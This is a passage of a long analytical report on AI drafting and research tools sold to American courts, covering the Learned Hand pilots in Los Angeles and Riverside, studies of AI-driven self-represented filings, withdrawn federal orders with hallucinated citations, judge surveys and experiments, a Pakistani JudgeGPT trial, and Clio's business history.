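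Learned Hand has used its Michigan contract to market itself elsewhere. By March 2026 it was saying publicly that trial courts in ten states also used its technology. Klapper's Stanford biography mentions courts in ten states serving more than 20 million Americans. Los Angeles County has over 10 million residents and Michigan about as many, so if the total includes those two, the remaining courts must be small. Use can also be very limited. One of the company's California customers had paid $10,000 and given seven people access.

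The sales page lists a cooperative purchasing contract that covers 15 states, including California, Florida and Virginia. Under such a contract, a court can usually buy on terms that other states have already negotiated instead of seeking its own bids, so selling to more courts may not require much new paperwork.

### Two pilots in California

*California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (Pulitzer Center, 2026) is the fullest account of what courts have bought. CalMatters, the nonprofit newsroom that produced it, obtained contract documents and emails about pilots in Los Angeles and Riverside counties. Both courts started their pilots with Learned Hand in February 2026.

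The Los Angeles court has nearly 600 judges and other judicial officers in 36 courthouses. People file about 1.2 million cases there each year, or roughly 2,000 for each judicial officer. Many of those are minor, but contested motions in even a small share of them create a lot of reading. Riff told the Daily Journal's podcast that the delay after a filing depends largely on how much work the research attorneys can take on. Their work is a natural place to try AI, since a tool that sped up their reading would shorten the delay without changing the judge's part of the job.

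Six civil judges and their research attorneys got access to the tool. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, told CalMatters that they mainly used it to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. According to KFI AM 640, the court planned to use it mainly on civil motions, including motions for summary judgment and requests to approve class-action settlements, which bind a large group of people to one agreement. The pilot is due to run into early 2027.

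In Riverside, seven attorneys use the tool, mainly to draft research memos for judges. They work on civil cases and on probate cases, which deal with wills and estates. Jason Galkin, who runs the court's administration, said they were "kicking the tires" and did not use it for tentative rulings.

The Los Angeles contract is worth roughly $314,000, or about $52,000 for each of the six judges. A licence would almost certainly cost much less. Research attorneys also use the tool, so it has more than six users. The Daily Journal describes a product that the court is developing under a one-year contract, which suggests that part of the money pays for adapting the software for the court. The contract also includes a plan to test it in criminal, family and probate cases. Much of this work would cost about the same for sixty judges as for six.

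Riverside's $10,000 comes to about $1,400 per attorney. That may be misleading in the other direction, because a startup has good reason to charge a large court very little for a trial. The price of equipping a whole court probably lies between the two, which is a wide range for a budget.

The value of the tool at any of these prices depends on how many hours it saves, which Learned Hand did not say in its Michigan or Los Angeles announcements. The company told CalMatters that it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by late May 2026. Neither California court seems to have published any since.

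### Old motions and live cases

It is unclear whether the Los Angeles pilot has been used on live cases. A court spokesperson told CalMatters in May that testing used motions judges had already decided, separately from live cases, and that the court was "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into service. However, the contract allows tests on live cases. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs knew of any tests on their cases.

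Earlier statements had given a different impression. In March, Learned Hand announced that judges would get help with research, analysis and drafting as they prepared for and managed their cases. In the same announcement, Slayton said that any exploration of AI was limited to administrative or research support. KFI AM 640 reported that judges had to review and edit an AI draft before it became a tentative ruling. The court would have little need for that rule if every motion were an old one.

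Riff has been the most emphatic. In April he defended the pilot in *No 'Horror' here* (Riff, 2026), a letter answering the same column by Justice Gilbert that McCormack replied to. In Daily Journal's June article *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026), he flatly denied that judges were using generative AI to draft orders.

These accounts are consistent if the judges have been practising on old motions and discarding the drafts, and the March statements described what the court hoped to do later. That is probably what happened, but outsiders have only the court's word for it. Publishing a list of the motions used in the tests would settle the question and should do little harm, since judges had already decided those motions.

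Testing the tool on old motions can show whether it finds the right cases and describes the record accurately. But it shows little about how a busy judge responds to a persuasive draft an hour before a hearing, which is one of the main questions about the tool. It shows even less if the judge remembers how the motion came out. The court could get part of the answer by giving old motions to judges who had never seen them, some with an AI draft and some without, and comparing their decisions.

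### When litigants would find out

Both courts' generative AI policies require disclosure only when AI wrote all of a motion, decision or other document, so a judge who rewrote one paragraph of an AI draft would have nothing to disclose. Because Los Angeles requires its judges to review and edit every draft, rulings from the pilot should almost never require disclosure, except perhaps when a judge ignores that rule.

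The courts took this threshold from a statewide rule, the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), which requires a judge deciding a case only to consider whether to disclose. The statewide duty to disclose covers only work that the court gives to the public, so in any case it would not normally apply to an attorney's memo to a judge.

Courts can defend this by pointing out that they don't name the clerk who drafted a ruling either. In Los Angeles, a party who receives a tentative ruling can also challenge its mistakes at the hearing, whether a person or software wrote it. This is a better safeguard than the plasterer has in the AAA's system, where the parties never see the draft award. But it works best for a party with a good lawyer. A tenant without one may not know that a cited case is irrelevant, and would have more reason to check if the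 court had mentioned the software.

### Judges who object, and the court's reply

A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot, who spoke anonymously, worried that an AI draft becomes a judge's "reference point" even if the judge does not adopt it, a problem known as anchoring. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, made the same complaint and said that a clerk's proposed ruling also greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position.

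Rob Oftring, the court's chief spokesman, replied that research attorneys and clerks have long helped judges with summaries, research and drafts without taking over the decision. This is essentially McCormack's argument against Gilbert, but it doesn't answer Hochman, who had already agreed that clerks and software have the same effect and thinks it is bad in both cases. A better answer would be a rule like Justice Tufte's, that everyone forms a view of the case first. The Los Angeles court has announced a duty to review and edit drafts, but that review happens after the draft has had its effect.

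Critics also worry about bias. Klapper told CalMatters that his machine might be biased, but that its advantage over human judges is that people can test it. He is right that nobody can test a judge on a thousand versions of a case that differ only in the defendant's name, but such tests are useful to other people only once they can see the results.

He argues more broadly that courts have no alternative to AI. He expects filings to rise faster than courts can hire, partly because people without lawyers now use tools like ChatGPT to bring cases, and he wants every judge and staff attorney to have an AI clerk. "The system is drowning and the flood hasn't even started," he said. The claim about filings matches what Tufte and McCormack had heard from other courts. It is a reason to spend money, but it doesn't show whether the court should buy a drafting tool or hire more research attorneys with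 the same money.

### Criminal cases and the Racial Justice Act

The sharpest disagreement is over cases in which the tool has not yet been used. The Los Angeles contract allows its use on two kinds of criminal motion. In a motion to suppress, the defendant asks the judge to exclude evidence from the trial, often because the police obtained it unlawfully. In a motion for post-conviction relief, someone already convicted asks the court to review the case.

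Hochman called this his greatest concern. He argued that if the software gets such a motion wrong, someone who shouldn't go to prison may be sent there, or someone guilty may go free. He accepts that lawyers and courts will use AI but would limit it to routine, repetitive work, largely because he does not know what goes into its analysis. His office is a party to these cases, so he has an interest in how judges decide them, but defence lawyers who would normally oppose him have similar worries.

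Slayton replied that the tool would stay in the civil division until the court's leaders were comfortable with it. The court reviews it every quarter, and a spokesperson said the tool must meet the standards expected of clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and sound, neutral analysis. The standards are reasonable, but officials would not describe in detail how they would decide that the tool was safe for criminal or family cases. A research attorney who misses one case in twenty might be good enough for a dispute over legal fees but not for a motion to suppress.

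Samantha Jessner, a senior judge who chairs the court's technology advisory committee, told CalMatters that she had only recently learned the contract covered possible use outside civil cases. Ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. She still thought the court had a duty to explore whether AI had a place in its work, and saw the pilot as the way to do so.

California's Racial Justice Act, passed in 2020, lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as tainted by racial bias. Prisoners send their petitions straight to the court, and courts have received a wave of them. If a judge finds enough merit in a petition, the court can appoint a lawyer, receive briefs and hold an evidentiary hearing before ruling.

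In March 2026 two judges who lead the criminal branch in Los Angeles, Yvette Verastegui and Olivia Rosales, told colleagues at a lunch that the tool might one day help with these petitions. A judge who was there said they explained that it could draft a tentative decision on whether to deny a petition or let it proceed. That judge called the idea outrageous and "an extremely perilous road", and argued that it would dehumanise the process and fix the court to its first analysis. A second judge who remembered the presentation said they would not use the tool even to summarise such a petition. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender who specialises in these cases, thought using the tool to review the petitions would border on unethical, because so much depends on the racial meaning of particular words.

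Klapper and Slayton both denied any plan to use the tool this way. A court spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits it but said nothing had begun. Klapper added that the company would have to build a separate module with the court and test it for bias, and that he was more hesitant about criminal work than other work.

His emails to Riverside are more enthusiastic. He proposed to begin with a common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes", and asked Sarah Hodgson, an executive at the court, to list the motions that caused the most trouble. His examples included the Racial Justice Act. About two weeks later, Hodgson named disputes over the exchange of evidence and over attorneys' fees as the most laborious. For criminal cases, the court suggested those with the longest paper records, such as death row prisoners' petitions and parole revocation hearings.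 Galkin has since said that Riverside has no criteria for expansion because it doesn't know whether it will expand.

Software saves the most reading on long records, but those are also where a reviewer would find it hardest to notice a missed page. In first-round decisions on Racial Justice Act petitions, the prisoner also may not have a lawyer yet. A mistaken "go forward" takes some of the court's time and comes to light in the briefs, but after a mistaken denial there may be nobody with the training to find the error. If the court ever uses the tool for these decisions, it would be safer to have it flag petitions that deserve a closer look than recommend denials.

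### Products from the established vendors

Several companies sell AI to courts, though Learned Hand calls itself the only AI company built exclusively for the judiciary. Before California's rule took effect in September 2025, 19 courts had told the Judicial Council of California that they planned to start using generative AI. About a dozen of the 51 courts that had answered CalMatters's records requests by May 2026 said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

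LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters own the two dominant American legal databases, Lexis and Westlaw, and have added AI to them. The policy that Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025) adopted in December lists Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Grammarly as examples of generative AI. The policy covers these tools, but the court may not have bought all of them. Copilot is a general assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook, so it can help a court administrator with a letter or a clerk with a memo.

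Thomson Reuters (2026) describes how CoCounsel Legal shows each step of its research as it works. KeyCite, the company's citation checker, flags cases that later courts have partly overruled and warns of proposed changes to statutes. The company designed these features for lawyers who must verify a document before they sign it. Judges need the same checks, but they also have to compare both sides' cases, and a tool for lawyers is made to help build one. CoCounsel began as Arredondo's product at Casetext, so at Clio he will be competing with a later version of it.

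The older companies have a big advantage because judges already use their products. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a survey this year of 112 federal judges, in which more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The judges were more likely to use legal products, such as the AI tools in Lexis and Westlaw, than general ones such as Claude or ChatGPT. A court that already pays for Westlaw can try its AI without finding a new supplier, which no startup can offer.

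Ho and Martin, who work on legal AI at Stanford, think it would be "a fatal mistake" for courts to rely on these products alone. New abilities, such as planning a long search and revising it, have tended to reach general-purpose models first, and in their research the Lexis and Westlaw tools have typically done significantly worse than those models on legal tasks. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters also opted out of other efforts to compare products, so a court that wants to know which is best will have to run its own comparison.

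Ho and Martin propose that the judiciary set up a "playground", a secure website where judges and staff could try models from several companies under one contract. Stanford built its own by lightly modifying free software. It takes one or two full-time engineers and some part-time help, and the models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 students and staff, or very roughly a dollar or two per person. South Korea's supreme court is developing its own sentencing model for more than $7 million, but Ho and Martin think American courts lack the technical capacity to do the same.

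A playground would also let courts negotiate what happens to a judge's prompts. Ho and Martin warn that an AI company with a case before a judge should not be able to read that judge's prompts and adjust its strategy. The same concern applies when a vendor passes case files to outside models, so a court buying from Learned Hand would want a promise that also covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The price per head is low partly because it is averaged over thousands of people, many of whom probably use the site very little. It also covers only access to the models. A judge without a clerk would still have to upload the filings, work out what to ask and check every citation, which is the work Learned Hand charges for.

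## What studies and court errors show about AI in judicial work

Companies that sell AI to judges claim that courts are getting more cases than they can handle and that AI can safely help with them. Good evidence supports the first claim in the federal courts, but these hear only a small share of American cases. The evidence for the second claim is patchier, and much of it concerns models that are now out of date.

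### Federal cases without lawyers

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases going back to late 2004. They excluded prisoners' cases and mass litigation, such as the thousands of suits that can follow a product recall. For most of that period, about 11% of cases had someone without a lawyer on at least one side. The share was still 11.4% in the fiscal year ending in September 2023, but it rose to 14.5% and then 16.8% in the next two. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022 to 41,490 in 2025.

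The increase averages about 195 cases a year for each of the 94 federal district courts. Total civil filings were 14.4% above their earlier average, and self-represented cases made up 59% of that growth.

Almost all of the new self-represented litigants were plaintiffs. Their cases nearly doubled, while the number with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly. Shah and Levy also sorted 86 types of case by how often people had represented themselves before AI. The rise was steep where self-representation was already common, as in civil rights and foreclosure cases, and barely visible in the rest, which include patent and insurance cases. That fits with AI as a cause, since a chatbot can help someone describe discrimination in the right format but can't easily help them through a patent trial.

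Shah and Levy also matched the cases to 46 million docket entries. By the spring of 2025, a self-represented case produced an average of 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. The average also rose in cases where everyone had a lawyer, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Because the number of self-represented cases had also grown, their total entries were about two and a half times what they had been.

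Yet courts resolved about the same share of cases within 180 days as before the pandemic, and the outcomes hardly changed. Judges dismissed 63% of the self-represented cases that ended in that period, compared with 60% before AI, and the litigants still won fewer than 1%. The 180-day window misses slow cases, including most that go to trial. Still, these figures support the complaint about paperwork better than the one about delay. The study doesn't show whether staff are working harder to read the extra filings or giving each one less attention.

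Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts, which hear more than 90% of American civil cases, because filing there is cheaper and the rules are simpler, but they had not measured it by March 2026. If Clio wants to sell to state courts, it will need figures from those courts.

### How much of the rise AI explains

To look for AI more directly, Shah and Levy sampled 200 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, for each year from 2019 to 2026. They ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, two from 2023, seven from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 36 from early 2026, or 18% of the 2026 sample.

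The sample includes complaints by lawyers and by people representing themselves. It probably has too many by lawyers, because lawyers and journalists supply much of the archive the sample came from. So it shows that AI use in federal complaints is growing fast, but not that the new self-represented plaintiffs are the ones using AI. Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and do not claim to have measured a causal effect. Everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there was no group without it for comparison.

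*The New Pro Se* (2026) fills part of this gap by testing self-represented plaintiffs' complaints for AI writing. It covers about 2.8 million filings and finds nearly the same rise, from 11.3% to 16.9%. In civil rights cases and a mixed group of cases under other statutes, 13.9% of the recent complaints that were not on standard forms looked AI-written, after adjusting for false positives. These complaints had more citations and came disproportionately from first-time filers. Judges were more likely to dismiss them, and at earlier stages. AI may have encouraged people with weak cases to sue, or people with weak cases may have been more inclined to use it.

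Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy turned to AI as an explanation and neglected older causes. Household debt had grown to $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more borrowers were behind on their payments. The Trump administration had also cut back the federal agencies that sue on behalf of people who can't afford to. By October 2025, the consumer finance regulator had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers.

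The drop in the number of self-represented defendants weakens the debt argument, since people who fall behind on debts mostly get sued. Hardship could still lead some people to sue, for instance to fight a foreclosure or a firing. The enforcement argument fits the dates better, since more than half of the increase came in the 2025 fiscal year. But the share had already risen by three percentage points the year before, when those agencies were still at work.

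The two sides also disagree about whether self-representation rose during the last recession. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's own data as showing a 42% rise in self-represented filings between 2008 and 2012. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* supports the same argument with a much smaller rise of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. Shah and Levy cite earlier research that found the self-represented share stayed steady throughout the recession. The number of filings can rise while the share stays steady, and the result also depends on which mass filings a researcher excludes.

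Georgetown Law is on weaker ground about the detector. It points out that the published test of Pangram did not use legal documents and that such programs can wrongly flag people writing in a second language. But one false alarm in 800 old complaints is a test on legal documents, and a fairly convincing one. Its other objection is that light paraphrasing can hide AI text, which would mean that the true share is higher. (It also describes all 1,600 complaints as self-represented, which they were not.)

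AI probably caused a substantial part of the rise in filings, though nobody can say how much. This matters to a court deciding whether to buy software, because filings may fall again if a bad economy drove the rise, but probably won't if the cause was AI making drafting easier.

Georgetown Law also objects to describing these litigants as a burden. Their losses fell from 19% to 13% of resolved cases and their settlements rose from 20% to 23%. Some of them may be getting something they deserved, so courts could be doing more good even if they have more work.

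### Two withdrawn federal orders

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI. One of them, Julien Neals of New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit accusing CorMedix of securities violations, in an opinion docketed on 30 June. Three weeks later, a lawyer for the company, Andrew Lichtman, wrote to him about misstated case outcomes and made-up quotations, some of them attributed to the defendants, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

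Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order, on 20 July in a teachers' union's lawsuit against state officials. The state's lawyers asked him to clarify it, and he replaced it three days later.

Neither judge explained the errors publicly until Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both on 6 October. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against the judge's rules and the law school's. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together public information from the docket. Both wrote that an early draft had reached the docket by mistake without the usual review. Their letters, dated a day apart, share several sentences almost word for word, so the two accounts may not be wholly independent.

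The inquiry established that staff in both chambers had used AI and that the results misquoted state law and referred to people who had nothing to do with the case. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists these errors. The inquiry did not establish how a draft got onto the docket or whether either judge had read it first. Grassley later said the judges had approved the orders, but neither judge wrote that in their letter.

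Both judges changed their procedures. Neals put in writing his ban on AI for research and drafting, which had only been verbal. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft before he sees it, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Both already used citation-checking software that contains AI, which shows how hard a complete ban would be to maintain.

These cases show the risks of AI, but they are also a reason for courts to use some kinds of software. A tool that compares each quotation with its source would probably have caught the invented quotations, and software could also lock a draft until a named person approved it. In both cases the other side's lawyers found the mistakes. A tenant without a lawyer might have missed them, and the orders would have stood.

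Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), also wrote to Grassley, explaining that a task force had issued interim guidance to all federal courts on 31 July, days after the two withdrawals. The guidance warns against handing decisions to AI and tells users to verify everything it produces, but it allows them to experiment. Shah and Levy write that federal guidance prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI, which does not match Conrad's description. The difference matters to anyone hoping to sell a drafting tool to federal judges.

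Judges can also attract criticism without making an error. In February 2026 a federal appeals panel commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI as an aid in a Texas election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) quotes the panel's warning against giving the public any impression that judges outsource their decisions. The panel was not sure that the case before it was the one the judge had discussed. A judge who reads those comments may well decide not to talk publicly about using AI.

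### The count of AI errors in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material, mostly invented citations. It held 2,184 cases from around the world on 10 October 2026, up from 1,522 at the end of May. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, downloaded the database and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves were involved in 885 of these and lawyers in 587. The remaining 20 or so involved others, including expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges.

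So judges account for perhaps 1% of the American entries. That doesn't show they are much more careful than lawyers, because an entry usually begins when a judge catches someone else's mistake, and only the losing side and sometimes an appeals court routinely check a judge's citations. Conrad told Grassley that his office does not systematically track even the AI errors that litigants make. The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, since nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents went unchallenged.

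An invented citation can also reach a ruling through a lawyer's papers, even if the judge never uses AI. In May 2026 a California appeals court reversed a judgment in H. C. v. Contreras. Charlotin lists it under both "Lawyer" and "Judge", with one fabricated case, which suggests that the judge's decision repeated an invented citation from a lawyer's papers.

Of the 117 database entries for American lawyers that name a tool, roughly 30 to 40 name a legal product such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis, by Vaquill AI's count. In one federal appeal, a lawyer's sources included Casetext, which Arredondo cofounded, and vLex, which Clio now owns, but the court did not determine which source had produced the errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up real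 documents before answering. Looking up documents did not by itself eliminate hallucinations, though vendors have since updated those tools and current rates are likely lower.

### How many judges use AI

The best survey of American judges, cited by Ho and Martin, is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 federal judges in late 2025, and only 112 (22.3%) replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used AI at work, most of them less than once a week.

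Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. If none of the 390 who didn't respond had ever used it, users would make up only about 13% of the sample. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on the judges who didn't answer. The survey did not include state judges, who are far more numerous.

Legal research was the most common use. ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* reports that 30% of the judges used AI for it and 15.5% used it to review documents. One in three permitted AI in their chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it, and about a quarter had no official policy. More than 45% said their court had offered no training.

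The large number of occasional users may be the most encouraging result for Clio, since these judges have tried AI and might use it more if it suited their work better. The bans are harder to interpret because some judges who report one may have staff who use AI without their knowledge. The New Jersey intern, for example, used ChatGPT in a chambers that prohibited it.

### Language models and judges on the same cases

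In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, as they explain in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote for them and they then edited.

The case had four versions. The defendant seemed sympathetic in two and unsympathetic in the other two. Within each pair, the lower court's decision agreed with precedent in one version and conflicted with it in the other. If a judge simply follows the law, the result should depend on precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

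GPT-4o behaved like that, and so did the law students in the earlier experiment. The judges did the opposite and were swayed by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to decide more like a human judge, but none worked. The 31 judges were split among four versions, with only about eight for each, so the experiment gives at best a rough idea of how federal judges behave.

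University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a second experiment, about choice of law, that Posner described in an April 2026 lecture. If a driver from one state injures a passenger from another, and only one of the two states limits the damages, the court must first decide which state's law applies. Some states use a firm rule, such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened. Others use a looser standard based on which state has the closest connection to the case. OpenAI's GPT-5 got the legally correct answer every time under both approaches. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

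Judges can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad result. Posner and Saran regard this as a strength, so Posner doesn't read the result as a victory for GPT. A looser standard gives judges discretion, so some of their "errors" may have been legitimate choices. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges, since students apply the law as rigidly as GPT does. Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, was amused by the first paper's stronger version of this argument, that GPT is worse than the judges because it decided as the students did.

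That inference holds only if the professionals were right where they differed from the students, which is the point in dispute. A defendant with an unattractive past has good reason to prefer to be judged by a student. It is also not obvious that a judge who gives way to sympathy is using wisdom gained on the bench, since the same habit would hurt people judges find hard to like. On the other hand, a legislature cannot foresee every case, and somebody has to notice when a rule produces a bad result. The experiments show that judges and models differ, but deciding which is better requires a separate view about what judges are for.

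Later experiments found that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored the justice of the result when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. This makes the vendor's standing instructions to the model important, because a judge who uses the product may never see them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these tests, and the newer ones probably make fewer legal mistakes. It is harder to guess whether they are better at judging when to bend a rule, partly because, as Posner pointed out, models learn from published opinions, in which judges do not always give their real reasons.

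### Judges with a suggestion in front of them

A court product would normally draft while a judge decides, so experiments on AI acting alone miss the main danger, which is that the draft may anchor the judge's decision. *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, is the classic demonstration of anchoring. German legal professionals read about a shoplifter, then rolled a pair of dice before suggesting a prison sentence. The dice were loaded to total either three or nine. Those who rolled nine suggested about eight months on average, and those who rolled three about five.

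Unlike the dice, which obviously had nothing to do with the shoplifter, an AI draft contains information about the case, and a sensible judge should give it some weight. That makes anchoring harder to detect. If a judge is inclined to grant a motion but denies it after reading a draft denial, the judge might not know whether the draft contained a good argument or merely acted as an anchor.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a pretrial risk score in some cases and not in others. The score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit another crime. In early results published in 2023, it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions, though there were some signs that it led to more lenient treatment of women and stricter treatment of men it rated as risky.

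Judges may not treat AI drafts the way they treat risk scores. Ignoring a score takes no extra work, but a judge who rejects a finished order has to write another one. A draft order also includes an argument, unlike a score. The Dane County design would suit draft orders well, but no court seems to have published such a trial.

Justice Tufte's rule of forming a view before looking at the model's output is the obvious remedy, but a judge who has written down a first view may cling to it when the AI then finds something important. Wills, at the University of Plymouth, notes research in which an interim evaluation, or just the order of the evidence, affected how legal professionals judged criminal cases. Clinging to a first view is probably the lesser risk, since the judge at least formed it by reading the file, but a court could test this.

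### A trial with 1,559 judges

The closest thing to a test of a court product on real cases comes from Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the country's judicial academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asked a question, the software searched about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, passed the ten best passages to the model, and cited them in footnotes that the judge could open.

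About half of Pakistan's trial judges enrolled, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The largest, with 1,197 judges, got the chatbot and six evening classes on how to use it. Another 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. Judges who took the chatbot classes sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 in the second group. They were also more likely to ask for help with a text they already had, and less likely to ask open-ended legal questions whose answers are hard to check.

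About a fifth of the judges in a typical district had received the chatbot and the classes by March 2024. Mehmood and colleagues estimate from court records that this led to 1,848 more resolved cases in a year, a rise of 6.3%. Appeals did not increase, and the judges did not report working longer hours.

An effect that large is a little hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole gain, each of them would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases than before. Yet each sent only a little over 200 prompts in 40 weeks, or about five a week. Some prompts may save hours, and colleagues may have picked up tips from the classes. But the estimate compares districts over a single year, and something else may have changed in the districts with more trained judges. It is reassuring that the districts looked similar beforehand.

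The evidence on quality is encouraging but indirect. The researchers had GPT compare pairs of opinions that the same judge had written before and after the trial began. GPT rated the later one better in about 59% of pairs from judges with the chatbot and the classes, and in 42% from judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers who read a sample made the same choice as GPT about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The researchers found no sign of greater bias about gender or religion in the wording. They won't know for several years how many decisions higher courts reversed. A steady appeal rate is only weak evidence that the decisions were right, because people also don't appeal when they lack the money or don't notice the mistake.

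American courts differ from Pakistan's in ways that could matter. Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, and only about a quarter of the judges in the trial were already familiar with tools like ChatGPT. An American judge with two clerks and a Westlaw subscription has less to gain. A judge with no clerk might gain as much as the Pakistani judges did. But the researchers built JudgeGPT to answer questions, while the tools American vendors have in mind would read the whole file and draft the order.

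No vendor seems to have published a study of how a product for American courts affects real cases, either in the California pilots or with the AI Arbitrator. The Pakistani trial shows that a court system can run such a study without great difficulty if it starts before everyone has the software. Los Angeles could first give a tool to a randomly chosen half of the judges in a division and compare their rulings with the other judges' for a year.

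## How Clio moved from law firms to courts

Clio had sold software to lawyers for 18 years before it set up a business for courts. Two software developers, Jack Newton and Rian Gauvreau, founded Clio in British Columbia in 2008. According to BIV's *Meet Burnaby's Clio, the Salesforce for lawyers* (2021), they had been looking for a business that could use cloud software, which runs on the supplier's servers and which customers use over the internet. They chose law after a friend at the Law Society of British Columbia told them how lawyers who worked alone or in small firms were struggling, as Erdelyi recalls in *Celebrating Clio's 15th Anniversary*, an article on the company's website.

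Their first product was practice management software, which keeps a firm's files, tasks, client details and bills in one place. It helped lawyers run a business but left the legal work to them. Shubham Datta, who handles acquisitions at Clio, told Asplund in *Shubham Datta, VP of Corporate Development at Clio, on Clio's $1B acquisition* that the company then added payments, accounting and document automation, and in early 2025 bought ShareDo, a British company that makes software for large firms. Before that, ABA Journal's *What's next for Clio?* (2024) had described a company long content to sell mainly to small firms and solo lawyers in the United States and Canada.

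### The vLex purchase and Clio's finances

Clio became a serious seller of legal AI by buying vLex, a legal research company based in Barcelona. It announced the deal on 30 June 2025 and completed it that November, after Spanish authorities approved it. Clio paid $1 billion in cash and stock, according to BetaKit's *Clio secures $500-million USD Series G as it completes vLex acquisition*. Robert Ambrogi's blog, LawSites, called it the largest deal in legal technology history in *Clio completes historic $1 billion vLex acquisition* (2025).

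To help pay for vLex, Clio raised $500 million from investors and arranged to borrow up to $350 million more. The investment valued Clio at $5 billion, up from $3 billion in July 2024. Part of that increase came from adding vLex, which Clio bought partly with its own shares. Clio's finance chief called the round a sign of confidence because existing investors had put in all the new money. Those investors know the company well, but no new investor tested the price. The best outside evidence for the valuation is that Oakley Capital, vLex's majority owner, agreed to take a large part of its payment in Clio stock.

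Clio is a private company, so most of what is known about its revenue comes from its own announcements. Sacra, which researches private companies, has published estimates consistent with those announcements.

| Date | Annual recurring revenue | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $100 million | Clio (2026) |
| 2024 | $235 million | Asplund, for Sacra |
| June 2025 | $300 million | Asplund, for Sacra |
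| November 2025, with vLex | $400 million | Clio, in LawSites |
| May 2026 | More than $500 million | Clio |

Sacra's *Clio vs. Filevine* (2026) puts Clio's growth in 2025 at 84%, but some of that came from adding vLex's subscriptions. The next few months are more informative because Clio made no purchase of that size. Sacra estimates that revenue rose from about $433 million in December to $500 million in April, a pace of more than 50% a year.

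Clio also said in May that it was profitable, without giving a figure. A courts business that takes years to earn anything would therefore not be an immediate threat to the company. Ambrogi (2026), in *Clio says it has surpassed $500M in annual recurring revenue*, guessed that Clio was now probably well ahead of Harvey and Legora, two newer legal AI companies that get more attention, but warned that such comparisons are hard because few companies in the field are public.

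Clio's user count depends on whom it includes. Before buying vLex, Clio reported more than 200,000 legal professionals on its own software. It now reports more than 400,000, including vLex's customers. vLex had 2.8 million registered users, but many of them had access through universities or nonprofit groups, and Clio leaves some of these out of its total.

Clio has not said how many of the 400,000 work in courts, but Datta told Asplund that vLex would extend the company's reach to courts, among others. McCormack may therefore start with some courts that already pay Clio, though perhaps only for a research subscription.

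### What vLex added

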